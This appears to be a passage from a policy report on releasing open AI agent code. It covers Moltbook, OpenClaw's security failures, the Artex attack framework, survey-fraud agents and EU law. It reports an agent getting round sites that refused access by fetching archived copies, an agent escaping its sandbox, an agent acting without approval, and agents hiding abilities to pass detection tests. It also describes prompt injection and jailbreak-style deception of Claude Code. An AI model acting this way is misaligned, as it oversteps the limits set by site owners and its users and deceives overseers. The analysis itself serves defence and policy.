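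*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found some behaviour that looked more social. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, enforced the customs of their communities, and became more hostile in threads that started with hostility. Unlike people, they drifted further from their declared personalities as they interacted and tended to drop an argument instead of escalating it.

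These findings are about accounts, and it is unclear how far they also apply to agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no human users take part in the interactions, which was false from the start. In early February, The Verge reported that people were infiltrating the site, and Reece Rogers described doing so in Wired.

People could affect the data in at least three ways. They could post directly while pretending to be an agent, as Rogers did. They could also tell a real agent what to write, such as a manifesto against humanity that would spread well in screenshots, or take over someone else's agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites reports that an exposed database revealed 1.5 million API keys and let anyone control any agent on the site.

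The second way is the hardest to detect, because a model did write the post. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) covers about half of the posts from the first 12 days and notes that outsiders cannot see an owner's instructions to an agent. Moltbook linked each agent to its owner's account on X, formerly Twitter, which helps identify who is responsible for the agent but doesn't show whether the agent chose its topic.

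The contamination weakens some conclusions much more than others. The low rate of reciprocity describes what happened on Moltbook regardless of who wrote the posts. *MoltNet*'s finding about upvotes is weaker evidence about agents. An agent may have posted more because its instructions or memory made it respond to success, or because its owner saw the votes and told it to write another post. An agent that departs from its declared personality may also simply have received new instructions. Votes are unreliable evidence too. A tenth of the posts received 96.64 percent of them, according to a study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), so a few people promoting their own agents could have had a large effect on which posts the public noticed.

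Moltbook was more clearly useful for studying security. Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts that leaked API keys and other login tokens, and discussions of attacks ranging from guessing passwords to systems of cooperating agents. *Behind the Prompt* classified 12.8 percent of the content as adversarial. Human involvement matters less here, because an exposed key can be misused whether an agent or its owner posted it.

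The posts may also affect later models, because companies gather training data from the public web. *The Moltbook Files* compared a model trained further on Moltbook posts with one trained on the same amount of Reddit text and found that the two changed by similar amounts. This result is mildly reassuring about the harm from any single batch of posts, but it does not show what would happen if agents wrote a large share of the web.

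Since OpenClaw's code is open, researchers can run a more controlled experiment. They could start a few hundred agents on a private forum, record every instruction and memory, and vary one thing at a time, such as whether the agents can see votes. The private forum would lack the variety of real owners, which was Moltbook's main attraction. A good compromise would be to recruit owners who agree to share their agents' instructions and logs, and then compare what the agents posted with and without prompting.

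### What a closed product would share

A closed agent with the same powers could have caused most of the harms OpenClaw's users suffered. For each harm, the table lists the main cause and, separately, what publishing the code added.

| Harm | Main cause | What open code added |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers commanding an exposed agent | Self-hosting, wrong settings and faulty access checks | Attackers could study the checks, and the publisher could not shut the agent down |
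| Malicious skills | A marketplace open to anyone, and skills with the agent's full powers | Little |
| Prompt injection | A model that follows planted text, with wide access and lasting memory | Some help in designing attacks |
| An unrequested dating profile | Vague instructions and no approval step | Nothing apparent |
| Theft of stored keys | Unencrypted storage | Attackers could read where the keys were, though malware can search for them anyway |

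Closed products have had similar problems. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that researchers had shown that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's closed agent, could break out of its confinement and reach files on a Mac. Anthropic had only partly fixed the problem. Trail of Bits also found ways to make Perplexity's closed Comet browser send private Gmail data to an attacker.

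Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, emphasizes access. OpenAI, a well-staffed company, also focuses on access when it runs persistent agents internally. It uses sandboxes, automatic review of the agents' actions, monitoring, and a separate identity for each agent, so that an agent does not simply use an employee's permissions. OpenClaw's users can set up some of these protections too, but they have to know they need them.

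The strongest argument against releasing OpenClaw openly is that its developers cannot fix a known problem for every user. A company that hosts an agent can turn on a sandbox for all its customers in one afternoon, disable a malicious skill everywhere and see which accounts behave strangely. The OpenClaw Foundation can remove a skill from ClawHub and choose a safer default for the next release, but it cannot make anyone install that release. The owners of tens of thousands of forks have to copy the change themselves.

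But the foundation does control the default settings, and it has not yet used that control to protect newcomers. Most of them install the official version and leave its settings alone, so turning the sandbox on by default would protect many of them without restricting the code. Experts could still turn it off. Making version 2.0 easier to install before making it safer was a product decision that a closed company eager for customers could also have made.

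## Deliberate misuse of open browsing agents

OpenClaw mainly endangered the people who ran it, but a user can also deliberately turn an agent against others. Approval screens and sandboxes do little to stop this. Researchers have warned that users could use agents to commit fraud, send spam, open fake accounts, collect personal data or get around websites' rules. Documented incidents are rarer, and the clearest ones involve open-source hacking tools, which do a different job from a browsing agent like Magentic-UI.

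### Warnings about browsing agents

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks on live websites, such as planning a trip or comparing products. In their ethics statement, they warn of automated scraping of personal information, more sophisticated phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money) and ways around websites' access controls. Something like the last of these happened in their own tests. When a website refused access, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes retrieved an archived copy of the page instead. The tasks were innocent, and in one case the model was looking for a class schedule, but the same workaround would be useful to someone whom a site had deliberately blocked.

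The rest of the statement is a prediction, because Jang and colleagues did not ask any agent to do harm. Their results also suggest that open models were much weaker at long tasks. Opus 4.6 met every requirement in 44.5 percent of tasks, while the best open-weight model they tested did so in 13.5 percent. But they tested only fairly small open models, and stronger open and closed models have appeared since.

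Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, analysed 221 Reddit posts about agents and interviewed 14 users. The dangers they list include malicious exploitation, surveillance and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access). But they set out to study unintended harm, such as an agent buying the wrong item, and they discuss these dangers as risks of using an agent. Their study is evidence of what goes wrong for users and what worries them, but it does not measure how often people deliberately misuse agents.

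People warn that open browsing agents could be used for spam and fake accounts because an agent that can open an account and post a comment for its owner can do the same under other names. The reasoning is sound, but spammers automated these tasks with ordinary scripts long before language models, so we can't tell from this reasoning alone how much open agents would add to the problem.

### Hacking with open frameworks in late 2026

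In the summer of 2026, a developer known as Autumn-27 published Artex, an open-source framework for penetration testing. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user connects a language model, and Artex directs a group of agents through the stages of an intrusion. Criminals and state-backed groups soon began using it to attack systems without permission.

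The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also said that Artex enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets at once. Attackers have used it against banks in South Korea and financial institutions in Japan. Amazon found one campaign that used deepfakes to try to get past the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges, a tactic similar to the fake accounts researchers had warned of.

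Artex was suspected of involvement in a series of outages at Microsoft 365, the US aviation regulator and several banks that began around the time of the FBI's alert. Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence had emerged linking them to the tool.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attacks of this kind. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent framework and listed five others.

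The NCSC said that the weaknesses were familiar and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But it also described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability", because agents work quickly, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. These statements can both be true, because an attacker who can cheaply check every system a company owns will probably find the one that everybody forgot, even with old methods. The NCSC added that the agents were noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

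### Taking the code back

Cox (2026) reports in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that Artex's developer, Autumn-27, removed the tool from GitHub in October, condemned the attacks and said that Artex would become closed-source. By then other people had copies, and several told Cox's publication, 404 Media, that they were still distributing the tool. The FBI found that Artex was also spreading through forks, adapted versions and a commercial edition.

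The available counts suggest that use grew after the withdrawal. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, gives 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. About 90 percent of these (7,596) first appeared after the developer removed the code. The removal clearly didn't stop the growth, but it need not have caused it. Some panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, and publicity about the attacks probably attracted new users.

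ThreatBook soon had the same experience. It discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, its AI tool for penetration testing, after attackers abused it. Independent forks remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

### Misuse of closed agents

Attackers have misused closed agents too. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic (2025) reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

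Keeping the product closed did not prevent this attack, but Anthropic could see it and intervene because it hosted the model. It could have done much the same if it had published Claude Code's scaffold and kept control of the model. When someone runs an open scaffold with a local model, no provider can see the attack or intervene.

Attackers can also weaken a provider's control without running models locally. Amazon described groups that used Artex to steal credentials for AI models, then used the stolen access to run more agents that searched for more credentials. A provider that notices the abuse can cancel the stolen key, but may be able to trace it only to the customer it was stolen from. Illegal resellers also hide who is making the requests.

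Artex can work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI said this was because the models were capable, fairly cheap, and showed no obvious guardrails when the attacker described the work as penetration testing. If the lack of guardrails matters much, refusals by other companies' models are turning some attackers away, but the FBI's observation can't separate the effect of guardrails from that of price.

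These cases have different implications for a publisher deciding whether to withhold an interface. Artex's parts were not new, but it combined them so that people with little skill could use them. This is evidence that packaging matters, so a publisher of an attack framework has a good reason to keep the finished application private.

The argument is weaker for an application like Magentic-UI. Its interface helps a person edit a plan, watch a browser and approve actions, but someone opening fake accounts in bulk would want the work to run unattended. A programming library such as Browser Use suits that purpose better. A publisher who released the library but withheld the interface would inconvenience researchers and beginners, while skilled abusers would still have the part they wanted. OpenClaw falls between the two, because a beginner can give it a job by text message and leave it to work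 alone.

### A method for judging what a release adds

Whether a harm could happen is a different question from whether a release makes it more likely. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for answering the second question. Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many tasks. The method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would do what to whom.
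2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning what those people can already do without the release.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what the release adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. A common mistake is to show that someone can do harm with an open model without checking whether a search engine or a closed model would have worked just as well.

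The method was developed for models with open weights, but it also works for agent applications if the comparison in the second step includes closed agents, earlier open ones and people hired to do the work. Automated fake respondents in online surveys are a good example, because researchers have tested both the agents and the defences against them.

### The threat to online surveys

Survey platforms pay people small sums to answer questions. Someone could use agents to answer surveys in bulk, either to collect the money or to change a result. Both would damage research, and changing a result could also mislead voters and politicians.

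Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent to see how well this could work and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). Software extracts the survey questions and passes them to a language model along with an invented person's age, education, income and other details. The model also receives its earlier answers so that it stays consistent. Most of the tests used OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model, with a single prompt of about 500 words.

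Researchers include attention checks in surveys to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood's agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials of these checks, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. It also hid abilities that would have given it away, declining 97.7 percent of the time when a survey asked for something few people can do, such as writing a program in an old computer language.

It was also easy to bias. It named China as America's main military rival in 86.3 percent of trials, but in 11.7 percent after Westwood told it never to answer in a way that was negative toward China.

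A small number of fake answers can change the result of a close poll. If the leading candidate has *d* more supporters in the sample than the rival, adding *d* + 1 fake supporters of the rival reverses the order. A lead of one percentage point in a poll of 1,599 people is about 16 people, so 17 fakes would be enough. Westwood made this calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have reversed the lead, and 55 to 97 would have pushed the new result outside the margin of error.

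Fifty-two dishonest people could have the same effect without AI. The agent adds to the risk if it makes dishonest answers cheaper to produce or harder to detect.

### Existing substitutes and defences

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that there was already a global industry of people filling out surveys under false pretences. They share advice on social networks, and some buy and sell worker IDs for Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site for small paid tasks. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English.

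Simple scripts are another substitute that can submit forms in bulk, but their answers tend to be random or repetitive, and attention checks were designed to catch them. A language model removes that weakness. Reading the answers by hand may not do much to identify the AI-written ones either. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which people correctly recognised AI-written text only 40.45 percent of the time.

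Westwood's results are less informative about defences that monitor how a respondent behaves. To save time, he generated most of the answers without using the part of the software that operates the survey page. The 99.8 percent figure therefore measures how well the model answers questions, not how often a complete agent would get past a platform's defences.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested complete agents. They ran 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, on three closed agents (OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Manus) and on agents that outside experts had built to avoid detection. Five tests worked well, including one that examined how the respondent typed and two that used prompt injection, the weakness that lets attackers hijack Browser Use. For the prompt injection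 tests, the researchers hid instructions in the page that only software would read, so they could identify an agent if it followed them.

Only 2.4 percent of the people failed any of the five tests. Every unassisted run by the closed agents failed at least one, even with extra instructions on avoiding detection. With a person's help, the failure rate fell to 66.7 percent of runs for Atlas and 96.7 percent for Manus, although Zhang, Walatka and colleagues suspect that a flaw in the survey's design lowered these figures.

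### What an open agent adds

An open agent could in principle evade detection better than a closed one, because its user can remove refusals from the scaffold and adapt the code to the survey. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues repeated their experiment with an open-source framework to rule out that the closed products' guardrails had affected the result. The tests still caught every run. They also caught every run by six agents that experts had built without knowing what the survey contained.

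A seventh expert, who knew all five tests and could practise on the survey, used Claude Code, a closed coding agent, to build an agent that the tests never caught. The expert did not try to get past one of the tests, Google's reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken the rules for using web browsers. The agent was the most evasive respondent in the study, and knowing the tests mattered more than having an open agent application.

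| | Simple script | Closed agent | Open agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | Some programming | A short instruction | Some setup, then a short instruction |
| Quality of answers | Random or repetitive | Coherent | Coherent with a good model |
| Who else can stop it, besides the survey platform | Usually nobody | The company that runs the agent | The model's host, if there is one |
| Five tests by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Not tried | Caught all unassisted runs | Caught all runs |

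The table shows where an open agent could still add risk. Its user doesn't have to go through a company that might notice one account answering a thousand surveys. It may also be cheaper to run. Westwood estimated that answering a typical survey, which pays $1.50, cost about five cents with a commercial model and almost nothing with a local one. That makes large-scale fraud more attractive to someone with a suitable computer.

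*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* puts more weight on ease of use. It warns that closed agents such as Operator can already complete surveys, and that open-source projects like AutoGPT extend these abilities, so that "even moderately knowledgeable users" can automate almost any task on the web. This is plausible for an open survey without identity checks, but beginners would be the easiest abusers to catch on a platform that uses good tests.

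One more open browsing agent therefore seems to add little risk. AutoGPT, Browser Use and many others are already free to download, closed products answer surveys after a short instruction, and the tests detected open and closed agents alike. The first such agents may have added more risk, but nobody measured it at the time.

### How far the defences can adapt

Defences differ widely between the seven platforms on which Zhang, Walatka and colleagues ran their survey. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6 percent on Prolific, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate among people tested in person, to 41 percent on the version that recruited through MTurk. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so these are not exact counts of agents. But the differences suggest that a platform's enrolment checks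 matter a great deal.

The team recommends that researchers vary their tests, because the only agent to escape had been designed with full knowledge of them. Publishing a test lets other researchers use and check it, but also helps people who want to beat it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues consider the undetected agent a limited threat because it took an average of 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to earn $1. This is a good argument about people who want money, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to change a poll. Reversing the least close of Westwood's seven polls would have taken 52 fake answers. At $6.23 each, they would cost $324, which is trivial for a political campaign or a foreign government. The main obstacles would be learning the tests in advance and getting enough accounts that the pollster would invite.

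Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, stress those obstacles. They distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a platform undetected and unaided. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second but wrote as if it were the third. On a well-run platform, an agent would also need a credible account history and would have to evade checks for suspicious patterns across many surveys. The distinction is useful, though one of the reply's five writers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

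Evidence from real surveys is mixed. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that chatbots were not yet doing this, but two of its authors worked for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies. In another team's pilot study with Prolific participants, 45 percent tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. This suggests that people were getting help from a chatbot, which they can do without an agent.

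The most striking incident happened outside the paid platforms. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care that researchers in Western Australia opened in September 2025 and advertised partly on social media. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. They don't identify the software, which could as easily have been a script connected to a chatbot as an open browsing agent. The main gap in the evidence is that researchers can often tell that something is wrong with their data, but seldom which tool caused it.

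### Withholding the dangerous part

Westwood faced a similar release decision on a smaller scale. He published the code that generates answers but withheld the scripts that enter them into survey pages, reasoning that nobody needed those scripts to check his analysis. He invited other researchers to contact him about access to them.

Rothschild and colleagues object that the withheld code prevents others from validating his central claims. They overstate this somewhat, since anyone can rerun the part that produced the 99.8 percent result. But they are right that others can't validate his claim that a complete agent can operate unnoticed, because it depends on the missing scripts.

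The compromise worked fairly well. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues based some of their test agents on Westwood's prompt, so defenders benefited from what he had published. Withholding the scripts probably did little to stop experts, who could build their own, but it denied beginners a ready-made tool. A publisher of a browsing agent could similarly release the general application but leave out any component used mainly to make an agent pass for a person.

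### Websites that refuse agents

Survey researchers who receive fake answers have to pay for them, find them and sometimes start again, though they had no say in the release of the software. Other website owners had no say either, and some have begun to refuse agents altogether.

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would prohibit unauthorised third-party agents from using its website and app, including indirectly through travel agencies. In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), the airline explains that customers who share their passwords with an agent may expose their data, and that the agent may make unwanted purchases or spend their air miles. United adds that passengers have to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no explosives or other banned items, and that legal rules require a human to do this.

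Bank of America told customers in early November never to give agents their user names and passwords, according to Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*. Smalley also reports that banks and airlines find it increasingly hard to tell customers from their AI agents.

In *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, the travel writer Ben Schlappig (2026) doubts that the ban is mainly meant to protect customers, and points out that its broad wording could also affect tools that search for flights bookable with air miles. United's security argument is reasonable, given how easily a hijacked agent can misuse a login. But a ban on all unauthorised agents also serves an airline's interest in having customers use its own app and see its own offers.

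In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity to stop Perplexity's Comet browser from shopping on Amazon with customers' accounts, and complained that Comet did not identify itself as an agent. In *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as that user.

Both positions have merit. A traveller who may book a shuttle seat by hand can fairly ask why an assistant may not do the same for them, especially if a disability makes the website hard to use. The shuttle company can reply that it agreed to serve people, who book one seat at a time and read the conditions. Much of the conflict would disappear if agents identified themselves and sites could set limits for them, such as a maximum number of bookings.

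Open code makes such an arrangement harder to enforce. Amazon could sue Perplexity because one company runs Comet, but a website has nobody comparable to sue over thousands of modified copies of an open agent. Anyone with the code can also change how the agent identifies itself. Jang and colleagues urge developers to respect sites' terms and robots.txt, a file listing what automated visitors may read, but a dishonest user can remove the code that does so. A ban therefore mostly affects customers who obey it, unless the site can detect agents as well as the survey tests did.

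### How strong the case for restraint is

People who favour holding back open agents can make three arguments from this evidence. First, easy-to-use agents let people do harm they could not otherwise have done, as the FBI says of Artex. Second, a publisher can't undo a release, as Artex's developer discovered. Third, websites such as United's bear costs they never accepted. This last argument applies even if each abuser does little damage, because every site bears the cost of detection.

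The usual reply is that skilled abusers have substitutes and that defenders need realistic agents to test against. The NCSC's remarks about familiar weaknesses and Litman's discovery of an industry of human fraudsters support the first claim. The survey research supports the second. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had to run agents against the tests to find out which ones worked, and Rothschild and colleagues want more studies of agents under realistic conditions.

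But defenders may not gain as much as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal whose agent breaks something can try another target, whereas a company has to keep its systems working. The NCSC therefore expects AI-assisted attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. Chismon was writing about network security, but website owners face a similar imbalance, since blocking a real customer by mistake costs them a sale.

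The reply is convincing for general browsing agents, which have many substitutes and honest uses, but much less so for a framework like Artex, which automates most of an attacker's work and spread to thousands of machines within months. Defenders need such frameworks for testing, but a publisher could supply them to known security teams without releasing them to everyone.

Nobody has measured how many people would give up if they had the library but not the interface. A laboratory could test this by asking beginners to submit fake answers to a mock survey, giving some of them a finished agent application, some only a programming library and some a closed agent. If the first group did no better than the others, the argument from ease of use would be much weaker for browsing agents. If it did much better, publishers would have reason to consider the interface more carefully than the underlying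 code.

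## Release terms and European law for publishers of agent code

A publisher worried about misuse has six common options between full release and no release, and can combine them.

| Terms | What the publisher can enforce | Cost to researchers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | Nothing, once a user changes them | Very low | NanoClaw, which runs its agents in containers by default |
| Permissive licence with advisory limits | Only the copyright notice | Very low | Magentic-UI |
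| Licence that forbids named uses | A legal claim against users it can identify | Legal checks, and difficulty combining the code with other software | n8n's agent builder |
| Access on application | Who gets the first copies | Delay, and dependence on the publisher's judgement | Westwood's scripts for operating survey pages |
| Hosted research service | Limits on every user while the service runs | No control over the scaffold or the version | The OpenAgents demo |
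| Code without weights | Nothing directly, though the model's host can refuse requests | The model may change or disappear | OpenAI's Codex |

A license's ban on specific uses works best when those uses are visible. n8n's Sustainable Use License allows companies to run the software for their own purposes but not to sell it as a service. These terms protect n8n's income rather than the public, and n8n can enforce them because a company selling a rival service has to advertise it. A clause against survey fraud would be much harder to enforce because people who answer surveys under false names do it in secret.

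Giving code only to people who apply for it suits software that few people need, such as Artex. But a single recipient can leak the code, and a researcher who wants to repeat a study years later depends on the publisher still answering requests.

A hosted service gives the publisher the most control, but somebody has to keep it running, which was a problem for the OpenAgents demo. A laboratory could reduce the drawbacks for researchers by letting approved teams upload their own prompts or approval screens, while keeping the logs and the power to ban users.

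A publisher can also withhold weights only for a time, as Microsoft did for two months with Fara1.5.

### What the AI Act exempts

Some legal duties apply regardless of the licence. The two European Union (EU) laws that matter most for agent code are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems mainly according to their use, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. Both can apply to publishers outside Europe whose software reaches the European market. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes the three main United States federal proposals of late 2026. These proposals target frontier models and their developers and do not appear to cover a separately published scaffold.

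Article 2(12) of the AI Act, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption lapses if a system

- goes on the market or into service for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit,
- does something the act prohibits, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, or
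- falls under the transparency rules in Article 50.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers systems that interact directly with people or generate text, so it probably covers most agents built on language models. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It is obvious to a traveller who installed the agent, but not to a stranger who receives an email from it or sees a dating profile it wrote. Providers must also mark synthetic text so that software can detect it, with some exceptions. An open agent could do both by default, though anyone with the code could remove the notice and the mark.

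The open-source exemption therefore removes fewer duties than it seems to. Most of the act's heavy duties apply to high-risk systems, which the exemption does not cover. A browsing agent for ordinary errands has few duties under the act besides transparency, and the exemption does not remove the transparency duties either.

According to Recital 103, part of the act's explanatory introduction, the exemption should also not cover publishers who charge for a component or earn money from related services such as technical support. Putting code in a public repository does not count as earning money from it. Browser Use gives away its library but sells hosted browsers, so it might find it hard to rely on the exemption. A licence that forbids specific uses may not qualify either, because Recital 102 describes free licences as allowing people to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the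 software.

Article 53 has a separate exemption for models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that makers of open general-purpose models do not have to supply certain documentation to authorities or to developers who build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. The makers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

### Who counts as the provider

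The act distinguishes providers from deployers, though the same company can be both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

These definitions are hard to apply when one party publishes the scaffold, another makes the model and a user connects the two. Under the act, an AI system infers from its input how to produce an output. A scaffold with no model connected infers nothing, so it is arguably only a component. Recital 97 supports this reading, because under it a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as an interface. The argument is weaker if the publisher supplies an installer with a model already selected, because the user then receives something close to a finished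 system.

The likely results are as follows, with the model's maker responsible for the model in every case.

| Who joins the scaffold and the model | Provider of the agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller, for private errands | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| A shuttle company, for its own staff | Probably the company | The company |
| A start-up, which sells the agent under its own name | The start-up | Its business customers |
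| The publisher, before release | Probably the publisher, unless exempt | Anyone who uses it for work |

The second row is the least certain. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) classifies a company as a deployer if it uses a finished product without changing or rebranding it. But it generally classifies a company as a provider if it runs a language model on its own servers for its employees, even without substantial changes. A company that downloads an open agent and connects it to a local model fits both descriptions.

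Responsibility can also move after release. If an employer uses a general browsing agent to rank job applicants, it has changed the agent's intended purpose and, under Article 25, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must normally cooperate by supplying information. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, this obligation does not apply if the original provider expressly specified that the system must not become high-risk.

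Advice can therefore have a legal effect even if it does not stop a fraudster. In its transparency note for Magentic-UI, Microsoft does not recommend the software for high-risk decisions, but this wording may not be explicit enough to have that effect. A publisher who wants this protection should state plainly that nobody may turn the agent into a high-risk system. The statement is safer in the instructions than in the licence, where it might look like a restriction on use.

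The publisher of a general agent may advertise it as able to do almost anything, and it is unclear how far this claim makes high-risk uses part of the agent's intended purpose. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification and on transparency at about the same time as the July amendments, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the act but not necessarily high-risk ones. It also argues that model makers, system providers and deployers already each lack information that the others have, and that agents worsen this problem. An open scaffold helps because a deployer can read which tools the agent may call and can record every call.

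This would also make it easier to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider's first task. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the act's requirements. Access to the scaffold would not solve that problem for an employer whose hosted model changes without notice.

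### Manufacturers, volunteers and stewards

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts most of its duties on manufacturers, meaning people or organisations that supply digital products commercially under their own name. From December 2027, manufacturers must deliver products that are secure by default and have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must fix flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

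An unpaid developer who gives code away has none of these duties. According to the draft *CRA FAQ* (2025) from ORC Working Group, which helps open-source projects with regulation, the act also does not cover individuals who earn money from a project without intending to make a profit. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance similarly excludes freely available software that nobody markets as part of a commercial activity.

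Treating companies and volunteers differently is reasonable. A company earns money from its product and can pay people to repair it, whereas a volunteer who faced five years of compulsory maintenance might never publish anything. A company that builds the volunteer's code into its own product has to check that code and is responsible for the security of the whole product. Substantially modifying an existing product can also trigger duties, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). But someone who downloads an agent directly from a volunteer has no manufacturer to hold responsible.

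The act created the role of open-source software steward for organisations such as foundations. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to specific open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures their viability. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* describes the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. as very probable examples.

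Experts disagree about whether an individual can be a steward. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) said in *OSS and the CRA* (2025) that "legal person" means a person or a legal organisation. The ORC Working Group believed individuals did not qualify, but was checking with the Commission. The working group's reading fits the text better, because the act defines a manufacturer as a "natural or legal person" and a steward only as a legal person.

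Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. Article 24, reproduced in Springlex's *Obligations of open-source software stewards*, requires them to document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. They must also cooperate with the authorities and report some security problems. They cannot put the CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, on the software they support. The act exempts them from administrative fines.

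The act covers software that people obtain and run on their own systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, software that runs remotely and that users only access is not a covered product. A company's downloadable agent can therefore fall under the act, while a purely hosted one like Operator does not. A laboratory that offers only a hosted research service would also avoid the act's duties. However, a server that a downloaded product needs to work can count as part of that product.

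### Which reports are already due

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker is known to have used. The other is a severe incident that affects a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives the deadlines:

1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event.
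2. A full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware.
3. A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market. It does not apply to unexploited flaws, so a company selling Browser Use's library would not have had to report the faulty website check merely because researchers found it.

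These deadlines are poorly suited to prompt injection. If criminals used a planted comment to hijack a commercial agent, the manufacturer might have to send a warning within a day. But the final report is due only after a corrective measure is available, and nobody has found a complete way to stop models from following planted text. The manufacturer could report a new filter as the measure, even though attackers might soon get past it. It is also unclear whether the authorities would treat a weakness shared by most language models as a vulnerability of one product.

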